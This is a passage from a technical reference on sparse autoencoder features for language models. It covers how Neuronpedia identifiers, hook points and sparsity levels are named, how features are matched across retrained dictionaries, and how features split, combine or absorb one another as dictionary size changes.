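| Reconstruction | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Loss | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two files reconstruct the activation identically, both mistakenly leaving out Texas, but feature 1 represents Texas in file A and cats in file B.

The general proof uses a permutation matrix $P$, a grid of zeros and ones that rearranges a list without changing its entries. Reordering the features turns $W_{\text{enc}}$ into $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ into $Pb_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ into $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$. The new strengths and the new reconstruction are

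$$f'(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(PW_{\text{enc}}\,x + Pb_{\text{enc}}) = P f(x)$$

$$\hat{x}' = W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}P f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = \hat{x}$$

The first line holds because ReLU acts on each entry separately, so rearranging the list before or after applying ReLU gives the same result. The second holds because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. The penalty in the loss is a sum of the strengths, which does not depend on their order, so the loss stays the same too.

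The loss is therefore the same for every order of the features. Training starts from random values, so which feature ends up in position 650 is a matter of chance. Three features have six possible orders. For the 24,576 features in one of Bloom's dictionaries, the number of possible orders has more than 97,000 digits.

Neuronpedia's older guide uses feature 650 of a layer 6 dictionary for GPT-2 Small as its example and calls it the "Measurement" feature. Bloom's 6-res-jb, a dictionary for the same model and with the same layer number, also has a feature 650, but any connection to measurement would be a coincidence. A researcher has to compare directions or activations to find out whether a feature in one dictionary has a counterpart in the other.

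A feature's position in a dictionary is not always arbitrary. If someone trains a dictionary further from another dictionary's weights, the features may well keep their positions, but the identifier does not show that the dictionaries are related. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the first part of the list has to work without the rest, so an early position carries some information, although the order within that part is still arbitrary. Another sign that position can matter is Meng and colleagues' finding that low-numbered features had better labels in one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary.

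Neurons can be reordered in the same way without changing what a model does. A neuron's number is a dependable identifier in GPT-2 Small only because everyone who studies the model downloads the same published weights. Feature numbers are equally dependable as long as everyone uses the same dictionary file.

### What "layer 5" refers to

The layer number in a source name can refer to the residual stream before or after that layer, depending on the source. In the configuration for 5-res-jb, Neuronpedia gives the hook point, the named place in the model's code where the dictionary reads activations, as blocks.5.hook_resid_pre. This is the residual stream just before block 5 (a block is one layer of the model). For 20-gemmascope-res-16k, the hook point is blocks.20.hook_resid_post, the stream just after block 20.

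Nothing changes the residual stream between blocks, so the stream after block 4 is the same vector as the stream before block 5. By Gemma Scope's numbering, Bloom's 5-res-jb would be a layer 4 dictionary. The "res" in the name doesn't show whether the hook point is before or after the block. The Pythia-70M dictionary 1-res-sm is named in the same style as Bloom's, but its hook point on Neuronpedia is after block 1.

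Suppose a user takes a direction from 5-res-jb and adds it to the stream after block 5. Block 5 has already run, so the change can't affect it, and the experiment tests something different from what the user intended. Neuronpedia avoids this problem for uploaded vectors because the Python library requires users to specify the layer and the type of hook point separately.

### The sparsity level missing from the name

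A Gemma Scope source name gives the dictionary's width but usually not its sparsity, which is measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token. Google's Hugging Face repository for the weights, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, at one point held at least six dictionaries of width 16k for layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, with average L0 values of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304. The name 2-gemmascope-res-16k would fit any of them. Only the configuration on Neuronpedia identifies the hosted one, through a file path ending in average_l0_141.

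That choice follows Google's rule of designating one dictionary for each layer and width as "canonical", the one with an average closest to 100. Of the six, 141 is the closest. "Canonical" here means roughly "default" and is unrelated to canonical units.

The rule allows large differences within a source set. Google's Neuronpedia demo uses a dictionary at layer 20 of the same model, also 16k wide. Google lists its average as 71 active features, half the figure at layer 2. If a researcher finds more active features at layer 2 than at layer 20, the difference may come from the dictionaries rather than the model.

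Some names do include the sparsity. One Neuronpedia source for Gemma-2-9B is named 20-gemmascope-res-131k__l0-54, and its configuration also lists an average L0 of 54. A name in this form would have prevented the ambiguity at layer 2.

### When the configuration is missing or incomplete

Readers can usually resolve these problems by checking the configuration, but some pages lack one. A 2025 copy of the page for feature 10160 of 19-gemmascope-transcoder-16k shows "No Configuration Found" below a partial path that gives the layer and width but not the sparsity level or hook point. A 2026 page for one of the OpenMOSS team's Llama Scope dictionaries shows the same message and no path. The message also appears for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, but is harmless there because neurons are part of the model and need no separate file.

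Even a full configuration can be hard to interpret. The configuration for 20-gemmascope-res-16k gives the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". JumpReLU sets a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, while plain ReLU keeps every positive value. Someone who rebuilt the encoder with plain ReLU could find features active on tokens where the original dictionary had them at zero.

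The identifier must also include the model, because the source and index alone would not be enough to find a feature. Neuronpedia records that under Gemma-2-9B-IT, the chat version of the model, the weights for 9-gemmascope-res-131k come from the repository gemma-scope-9b-it-res. The Gemma-2-9B sources above use gemma-scope-9b-pt-res, where "pt" stands for "pretrained". In other cases, the site applies one dictionary to two models.

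### What a durable citation would need

A paper that cites a feature should let readers find the same one years later. Besides the identifier, readers need the exact weights, the hook point, the scaling, and a version number or checksum to show whether the weights file has changed. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code.

Scaling matters because the same feature can have different strengths in two equivalent files. In the toy dictionary, suppose someone doubles the encoder row for cats to (2, 0) and halves its decoder direction to (0.5, 0). For a text about cats where the feature's strength was 2, the strength is now 4, but the contribution is 4 × (0.5, 0), which is still (2, 0), so the reconstruction is unchanged. If a paper reports only a steering strength of 10, nobody can repeat the experiment without knowing the length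 of the decoder direction.

| What a reader needs | What Neuronpedia supplies |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | Usually a path to the files, without a revision number |
| Hook point | A field in the configuration, if the page has one |
| Scaling | No field for it on the feature pages, but the inference server can return the feature's vector |
| Version or checksum | Neither on the feature pages |

The inference server is the software that runs models for the site, and researchers can also run it themselves. According to Neuronpedia, it can return the raw vector for a feature. Publishing that vector with a paper would preserve its direction and length even if the original files disappeared, but working out when the feature activates would also require the encoder.

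Researchers can save the rest of an entry too. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes an API that provides all of the site's data, and full downloads for some dictionaries. A dated download records what the page contained at the time, including its labels, which may change later. Neuronpedia's recommended citation is for the whole site, under Lin's name and the year 2023, and doesn't specify a dictionary or version.

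The Python library is at version 1.2.0, and its download page has a SHA-256 checksum for each file. A dictionary's weights should be tracked at least as carefully, because a changed weight could alter a published result without any error message.

The files for attribution graphs have a similar gap. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* specifies a format in which the model and source set appear once, at the top of the file. For graphs that use the site's own feature pages, each feature then has a single number that combines its layer $\ell$ and index $i$:

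$$\frac{(\ell + i)(\ell + i + 1)}{2} + i$$

The formula gives feature 10160 at layer 19 the number 51821270, so the same feature can appear as 10160 on its page and under that number in a graph file. Software can recover the layer and index from the number because the formula never gives two features in a source set the same one. Links to the weights are optional, and the format has no field for the weights' version or checksum.

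### Whether identifiers have stayed the same

The names of sources seem to have been fairly stable. In the second half of 2026 the home page still listed Bloom's GPT-2 Small dictionaries and the ones from Apollo Research and Jordan Taylor, which are among the oldest on the site. The README's reversed name for Chanin's source set is the only sign of a possible renaming, and it may be a mistake. The database behind the site has changed far more. According to Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, the database's structure was changing significantly from week to week before the code became public in 2025.

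The weights are less secure because other organisations control the repositories that hold them. Google later removed some dictionaries from the layer 20 folders for six widths, including 16k, in its *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* repository. The removed dictionaries had a learning rate, a setting for the size of each training step, other than 0.00007. There is no indication that Neuronpedia hosted any of them, but if it did, their pages would now have paths to missing files. Google also deleted folders named "canonical" from the repository for the 2B model. SAELens still accepts "canonical" as part of a dictionary's name, and its own list determines which file that name refers to.

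Hugging Face gives every change to a repository a code, such as f9b6898 for the removal of those dictionaries. Citing the code lets a reader retrieve the files as they were at that moment, even if someone has since deleted them from the current version. A full citation for the "source" feature in Gemma-2-9B would therefore include:

- the identifier, gemma-2-9b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/2146
- the path to the weights, google/gemma-scope-9b-pt-res/layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_68, with the code for the revision used
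- the hook point, blocks.20.hook_resid_post
- the length of the decoder direction, if the paper reports strengths

### A row, a direction or a concept

A feature's identifier can refer to a row in a file, a direction in one model, or a concept. Software treats it as a row. Researchers use it for a direction when they add "feature 2146" to the residual stream, and for a concept when they write about "the source feature" in a paper.

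The format guarantees only that an identifier leads to one entry on the site. For a dictionary feature, that entry corresponds to one row, as long as nobody has replaced the file. A researcher also needs the model and the hook point to get from the row to a direction. For a transcoder feature, the researcher needs two hook points, one for the input and one for the output.

A feature identifier does not guarantee that the feature corresponds to a concept. Feature 2146 in the Gemma-2-9B dictionary and feature 10160 in the Gemma-2-2B transcoder both have labels about the word "source", and both promote " source" and " sources". But Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.087% for the first and 17.976% for the second. The transcoder feature was active about 200 times as often as the other, and far more often than the word "source" appears in text. Its promoted tokens also include a colon, a comma and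 " of". The label may describe its strongest activations, but most of the time the feature must be responding to something else.

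## When two entries count as the same feature

The two "source" features come from different models, so their directions belong to different spaces and cannot be compared. Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model are easier to compare because both represent the same activations. Even then, there are no canonical units for deciding whether two entries are the same feature, so researchers have to choose a test, and a pair of features can pass one test and fail another. The four main tests are whether the features have similar decoder directions, are active on the same tokens, have the same effect when removed or added, and have similar labels.

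### Similar decoder directions

The commonest test is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two decoder directions $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so rescaling a feature doesn't change the cosine. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

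Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the average absolute cosine between two random directions as about 0.035 for Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. A cosine of 0.5 between two features is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, even though the directions are 60 degrees apart.

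The test needs only the two weights files, so a program can compare every feature in one dictionary with every feature in another without running the model.

### Activation on the same tokens

The activation test runs the same text through both dictionaries and asks whether the two features rise and fall together. If $f_t$ and $g_t$ are their strengths on token $t$, and $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ are their averages over the sample, the correlation is

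$$r = \frac{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)(g_t - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)^2 \; \sum_t (g_t - \bar g)^2}}$$

Suppose one feature has strengths 0, 0, 3, 0 and 1 on five tokens, and a second has 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2. Then $r$ is 1, because the second feature is always twice as strong as the first. If the second feature instead had strengths 0, 2, 0, 6 and 0, it would be active only where the first is inactive, and $r$ would be −0.47. In a long sample, two rare features that are never active on the same token have a correlation just below zero.

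Features with similar decoder directions usually have similar activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. The Neuronpedia dashboards for one pair, with a cosine of 0.99, show that both features activate strongly on the same inputs and promote similar tokens.

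Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a stricter check on dictionaries for Pythia-70M. For features with a match at cosine 0.7 or higher in every retrained dictionary, the median correlation was 0.90 with the best match and 0.03 or less with the second-best. So the nearest direction was usually a real counterpart, and the next nearest was active on different tokens.

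### The same effect when removed or added

Two features could be active on the same tokens and still affect the output differently. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that cosine similarity does not test whether changing one feature changes another. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not test the causal role of the matched features.

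Testing whether two features have the same effect requires an intervention. In ablation, a researcher sets a feature's strength to zero, lets the rest of the model run and records how the output changes. In steering, the researcher adds the feature's direction where the feature was absent. Two features pass if the same intervention on each changes the output in the same way. This test is the most relevant to users who want to change a model's behaviour, but it is also the slowest, because the researcher has to run the model again for each feature and text.

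### Similar labels

Labels are the easiest thing to compare on Neuronpedia, but they are the weakest evidence of whether two entries are the same feature, because many features can share a label and a single feature can have several conflicting labels.

Labels tend to agree when directions are close. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled the features of two dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. For a pair with a similarity of 0.97, both labels described adverbs of frequency, such as "often". For a pair at 0.75, both described percentage signs. For a pair at 0.27, one label described definite articles and other common words in legal language, while the other described punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose chose the close pairs for having two high-scoring labels and the distant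 pairs for having one good label and one poor one, so these pairs are only illustrations.

### A case where the tests disagree

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy model whose true features were known in advance, then looked for them in trained dictionaries. The model compressed 32 features into eight numbers and represented 22 of them well. In one dictionary of 128 features, feature 78 matched true feature 8 with a cosine of 0.9997, ignoring the sign. But feature 78 was not active on any of 500 inputs that contained true feature 8, so removing it changed nothing.

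The failure occurred because the model had saved space by storing true features 1 and 8 in opposite directions. Dictionary feature 78 pointed towards feature 1 and was active on every input that contained it. For feature 8, the encoder's measurement was negative, so the dictionary feature stayed at zero. Steering still worked in such cases, because pushing the model backwards along the dictionary feature's direction produced the opposite true feature. Dictionary feature 78 and true feature 8 therefore passed the cosine and steering tests but failed the activation and ablation tests.

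Keeping the sign would have exposed this mismatch, since the actual cosine was −0.9997. Some dictionary comparisons, including Jedryszek and Crook's, ignore the sign. But Bal also found a mismatch unrelated to the sign. In a poorly trained dictionary, a feature with a cosine of 0.92 never activated because the dictionary allowed only 13 active features at a time and other features always filled those places.

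Such failures were uncommon in the toy model's better dictionary, where two of the 22 matches never activated. Bal also wrote 83 concepts and looked for them in one of Bloom's GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which Neuronpedia hosts. Seven concepts had a close match, and one of those matches never activated. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens across Neuronpedia.

### Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching

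Comparing whole dictionaries also requires a rule for pairing their features. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B, so several features in A may share a partner. One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find these pairs.

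The two rules can disagree. Suppose each dictionary has two features, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching maximises the total cosine, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.4, rather than A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 1.1. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, the pairing of A1 with B2 is rejected and A1 has no match, although its cosine with B1 is 0.9.

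The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching has made little difference to the results. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching in principle, but found almost the same share of common features with both methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used nearest neighbours because that takes less computation and gives a result for each feature. When they switched to one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

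Nearest-neighbour matching finds a neighbour for every feature, however dissimilar the two are. Bal found that a few features in Bloom's dictionary were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Entries in a list of "most similar" features should therefore count as matches only above a minimum similarity.

### Why a threshold does not produce clean groups

The usual minimum for counting two features as the same is a cosine similarity of 0.7. Leask and colleagues chose this threshold by adding features one at a time from their 1,536-feature dictionary to their 768-feature dictionary. Features whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while those above 0.7 tended to make it worse because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice. They used the same kind of exploration to choose a threshold of 0.4 for two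 Gemma Scope dictionaries, so a pair with a similarity of 0.5 would match under that threshold but not under the usual one.

A cosine of 0.7 is also a looser match than it sounds. Two directions with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

A more basic problem is that matches do not carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose feature B is the direction (1, 0), A is (0.75, 0.66) and C is (0.75, −0.66). A and B have a cosine of 0.75, and so do B and C. But A and C have a cosine of only

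$$0.75^2 - (1 - 0.75^2) = 0.125$$

which is close to a right angle. With a threshold of 0.7, A is the same feature as B, and B is the same as C, but A and C are different features.

How the three are grouped then depends on the procedure. A program that starts a group with A will add B and leave out C, while one that starts with B will add both A and C. A program that links every matching pair will also put A and C in the same group, even though they have little in common. A high enough threshold limits how different A and C can be. If A–B and B–C both have a cosine of at least $t$, then A–C has a cosine of at least $2t^2 - 1$. Guaranteeing 0.7 for all three pairs therefore requires a $t$ of about 0.92, and few features have counterparts that close.

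### What happens when researchers train a dictionary again

The most direct test of whether a dictionary's features are unique is to retrain it with the same model, data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting weights. If training found canonical units, the same units would appear with every seed.

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Both were TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. They counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matching gave it the same partner for both encoder rows and decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. By this rule, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in a dictionary with 131,000 features for an MLP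 block of Llama 3 8B.

They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia model. About 35% of a typical dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added dictionaries and seemed to level off above zero. Many of the unmatched features had good labels, so a single training run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

The overlap depended heavily on the settings. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, dictionaries with ReLU and a penalty on feature strengths, the kind described at the start of this reference, were more stable than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity.

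Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each individual feature came back. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, and a billion tokens of web text in the same order. They took one dictionary as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. The reappearance rate of feature $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}$$

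where $e_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in dictionary $k$. The expression in braces counts as 1 if the nearest neighbour reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. A feature with a match in 71 of the 95 dictionaries has a rate of 0.75.

The average rate was also about 0.75, but few features were near it. Most came back either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They also compared several types of dictionary for the same layer:

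| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Variance explained measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, with 100% being perfect. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the TopK dictionaries fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

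In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) also tracked overlap during training, with a stricter threshold of 0.9. Li trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The share of features with a match in a dictionary trained from a different seed rose with training and reached 19.8% after about 200 million activations. Dictionaries with only 2,048 features reached 30.7% after half as much training. When Li instead trained on many passes over just 12,288 activations, hardly any features matched.

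Two of Li's dictionaries began with identical weights but received the training data in different orders. Their overlap fell during training and ended at 30.0%, so data order alone can lead dictionaries to learn different features. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order fixed in their experiments, which probably makes their features look more repeatable than they would be if another team trained the dictionary from scratch.

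Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection, so two of those dictionaries may resemble each other partly because of their shared starting point.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

The published figures range from about 20% to 75%, but they answer different questions:

| Study | Dictionaries | What counts as a match | Result |
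|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP, 131,000 features | Same one-to-one partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP, 32,768 features | The same rule | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,384 features | Nearest decoder direction at 0.7 or higher, averaged over 95 dictionaries | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream, 8,192 features | Nearest decoder direction at 0.7 or higher in both of two other dictionaries | 64% |
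| Li | Pythia-70M, residual stream, 16,384 features | Nearest decoder direction above 0.9, ignoring the sign | 19.8% |

The number depends on the rule. Requiring the encoder rows to match as well, or raising the threshold, can only lower it. If the chances are independent, a feature with an 80% chance of having a match in any one dictionary has a 64% chance of having a match in each of two. For one set of dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues' results give an average rate of about 75% but a stable share of about 52%.

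The dictionaries also differ in model, width, sparsity and length of training, and such settings can greatly affect how stable features are. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable after a billion tokens in their dictionaries with 64 active features per token, compared with 3.4% in those with 256. More than two-thirds of the features in the latter had stopped activating, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

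Studies of the same layer can disagree just as sharply. Like Lim and colleagues, Jedryszek and Crook trained ordinary TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. Fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7. Their dictionaries were twice as wide as Lim and colleagues' and were trained with a different recipe, but neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement. A claim that "30% of SAE features are reproducible" therefore applies to a particular training recipe and matching rule, and is weak evidence about a Neuronpedia dictionary trained differently.

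### What unstable features are like

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable features were rarer than stable ones, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to the spelling of words. Typical labels were "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'", whereas stable features had labels like "reflexive pronouns and words referring to oneself or others". Among labels that scored well, 38.9% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the labels for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones.

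Unstable features also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction quality or the model's next-word predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

GPT-5 could usually tell stable features from unstable ones by their labels alone. Gerasimov and colleagues gave it the labels of 50 stable and 50 unstable features, marked 0 or 1, without saying what the numbers meant. GPT-5 then sorted another 100 labels, half from each group, with 88% accuracy.

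The word "substring" in a label does not prove that a feature is unstable, however, because stable features are far more common. The well-scored labels came from 1,020 unstable and 6,547 stable features. By the percentages above, about 400 of the unstable features and 740 of the stable ones had "substring" in their labels, so a feature with such a label was still almost twice as likely to be stable as unstable.

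The weights of a single dictionary can also help predict which features are stable across training seeds. Lim and colleagues measured how crowded each feature's surroundings were, using its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in more crowded surroundings tended to be the stable ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every seed would have to find a direction with no close alternatives. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding alone identified the stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the feature was active and 87% for a combination of six measurements. This could be useful for a catalogue, where most entries come from a single training run, but Lim and colleagues tested it only on TopK dictionaries for small models.

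### Subspaces that come back when features do not

An unstable feature may disappear from a retrained dictionary even though the information remains. A dictionary's directions span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors one can make by adding those directions together in different amounts, and two dictionaries can span the same subspace with entirely different directions.

For example, suppose the unstable features of one dictionary are the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and those of another are (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Every cosine between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so there are no matches at a threshold of 0.7. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so each direction in one set is a combination of the directions in the other.

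Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They worked out the main directions along which one dictionary's unstable features varied, then used those directions to describe the unstable features of another dictionary. These fit almost as well as the second dictionary's own main directions. The unstable features were also more concentrated than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they spread over, was about 59% to 65% of the residual stream's dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The unstable features still spread over roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the shared region is large.

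Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example to show that the mechanism can cause instability. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of them lay in a single plane. Retrained dictionaries found the other 80 almost every time but found the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time, although they kept recovering the plane itself. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

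Li found similar results when trying to rebuild each decoder direction in one dictionary from the directions in a dictionary trained with another seed. Li counted a direction as rebuilt if the result had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original. A single direction was enough for 20% of the features, another 51% needed a combination of two to 32, and the remaining 29% could not be rebuilt even with 32. When Li randomly rotated the second dictionary, almost none could be rebuilt, so the successes were not simply a result of having many directions to choose from.

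The encoder rows, which determine when features are active, were much harder to rebuild, and 76% of the rows from the next layer's dictionaries had no good fit. Two dictionaries may therefore have the same vectors available to add to the reconstruction but differ in when they add them.

Lim and colleagues considered whether recurring subspaces might also produce false matches. In a crowded region, a retrained dictionary might contain a direction within 46 degrees of a feature even if it had no real counterpart to that feature. Their activation test is evidence against this, because the best matches were active on the same tokens, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. That result concerns features with matches, so it is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' account of features without them.

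### A defect in training or several valid descriptions

One possible reading of these experiments is that instability is a defect that better training will remove. The strongest evidence is that the share of unstable features depends heavily on the method. At 90.2% of variance explained, 11.8% of TopK features were unstable, compared with 3.8% of JumpReLU features, so about two-thirds of the TopK dictionary's unstable share was avoidable without a worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also made a more stable dictionary by pooling features from many runs.

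Jedryszek and Crook improved stability by adding a penalty on large weights. Under a strict matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, the penalty raised the share of active features common to all three seeds from under 2% to about 35% on Pythia-70M. Steering with a sample of features succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. But in the dictionary they used for steering, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained active, and 115 of the 300 they sampled got no usable label. They suspect that much of the benefit came from having fewer features, and that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 would have learned similar ones, but they did not train one to check.

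Alternatively, several descriptions of the same activations may be equally valid, and the seed merely selects one. Paulo and Belrose take this view, describing a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. This view would explain why about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, why so many directions can be rebuilt from combinations of others, and why some features that appear under only one seed have good labels.

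Gerasimov and colleagues found another hint that unstable directions are not only noise when they continued training their pooled dictionary. They had selected its features for coming back often, but some drifted towards directions that came back less often. If those directions were only noise, training for better reconstruction should not have favoured them.

The two readings may apply to different features. Differences between TopK and JumpReLU show that some instability comes from the method. Features that share a plane, as in the artificial example, may have no single correct set of directions to find. More stable results would not show that a method had found the model's own concepts. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data varies most, gives the same answer on every run, but few researchers take its directions to be the model's concepts.

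Stability is still informative, because it is not automatic. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the stable share collapsed. Many features in those dictionaries still had high-scoring labels, so retraining revealed a problem that the label scores did not.

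## Features that split, combine or absorb one another

Retraining a dictionary at the same size can produce a different set of features for the same model, and changing the dictionary's size also changes how much a single feature covers.

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier Anthropic research involving base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text. A larger one had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII, a standard code for plain text.

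In combination, one feature represents two or more independent ideas that occur together. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". This can also look like a split in "blue", since "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" are all narrower than "blue".

In absorption, a general feature remains but is inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers instead. A feature for words starting with S might be active on most such words but not on "short", because "short" has its own feature.

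### One feature becomes eleven

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had a "San Francisco" feature, which split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. The number of entries about a topic therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, and is poor evidence of how much the model knows about that topic.

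Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for the letter L in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 7112 responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 to those that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and whether two features are more useful than one depends on the task.

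Larger dictionaries also contain new features that did not split from any feature in the smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features near "San Francisco" in the two larger dictionaries, with nothing similar in the smallest. Rare topics tend to get their own features only in large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Even their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

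### Why sparsity rewards combination

Leask and colleagues illustrate combination with objects that have one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle). A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so each object activates two. A dictionary of nine can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, so each object activates only one.

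Suppose the model represents "blue" as the direction (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1). These coordinates omit the directions for the other colours and shapes. The activation for a blue square is then (1, 1). Decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, so the direction for "blue square" is (0.71, 0.71).

| | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
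| Strengths | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, with $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the combined feature reduces the penalty by 29%. The encoder can also distinguish a blue square from a blue circle. With an encoder row of (1.41, 1.41) and a shift of −1.41, the "blue square" feature has a strength of 1.41 for a blue square and zero for a blue circle.

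TopK dictionaries don't penalize feature strengths, but they reward combination too. A combined feature uses one of a token's limited places instead of two, which leaves room for another feature and a better reconstruction.

A dictionary needs 20 features to represent ten colours and ten shapes separately, but 100 to represent every combination. A small dictionary can't fit most of these combinations. When a dictionary is large enough to hold them, training favours the combined features, even though colour and shape are independent and the model may represent them separately.

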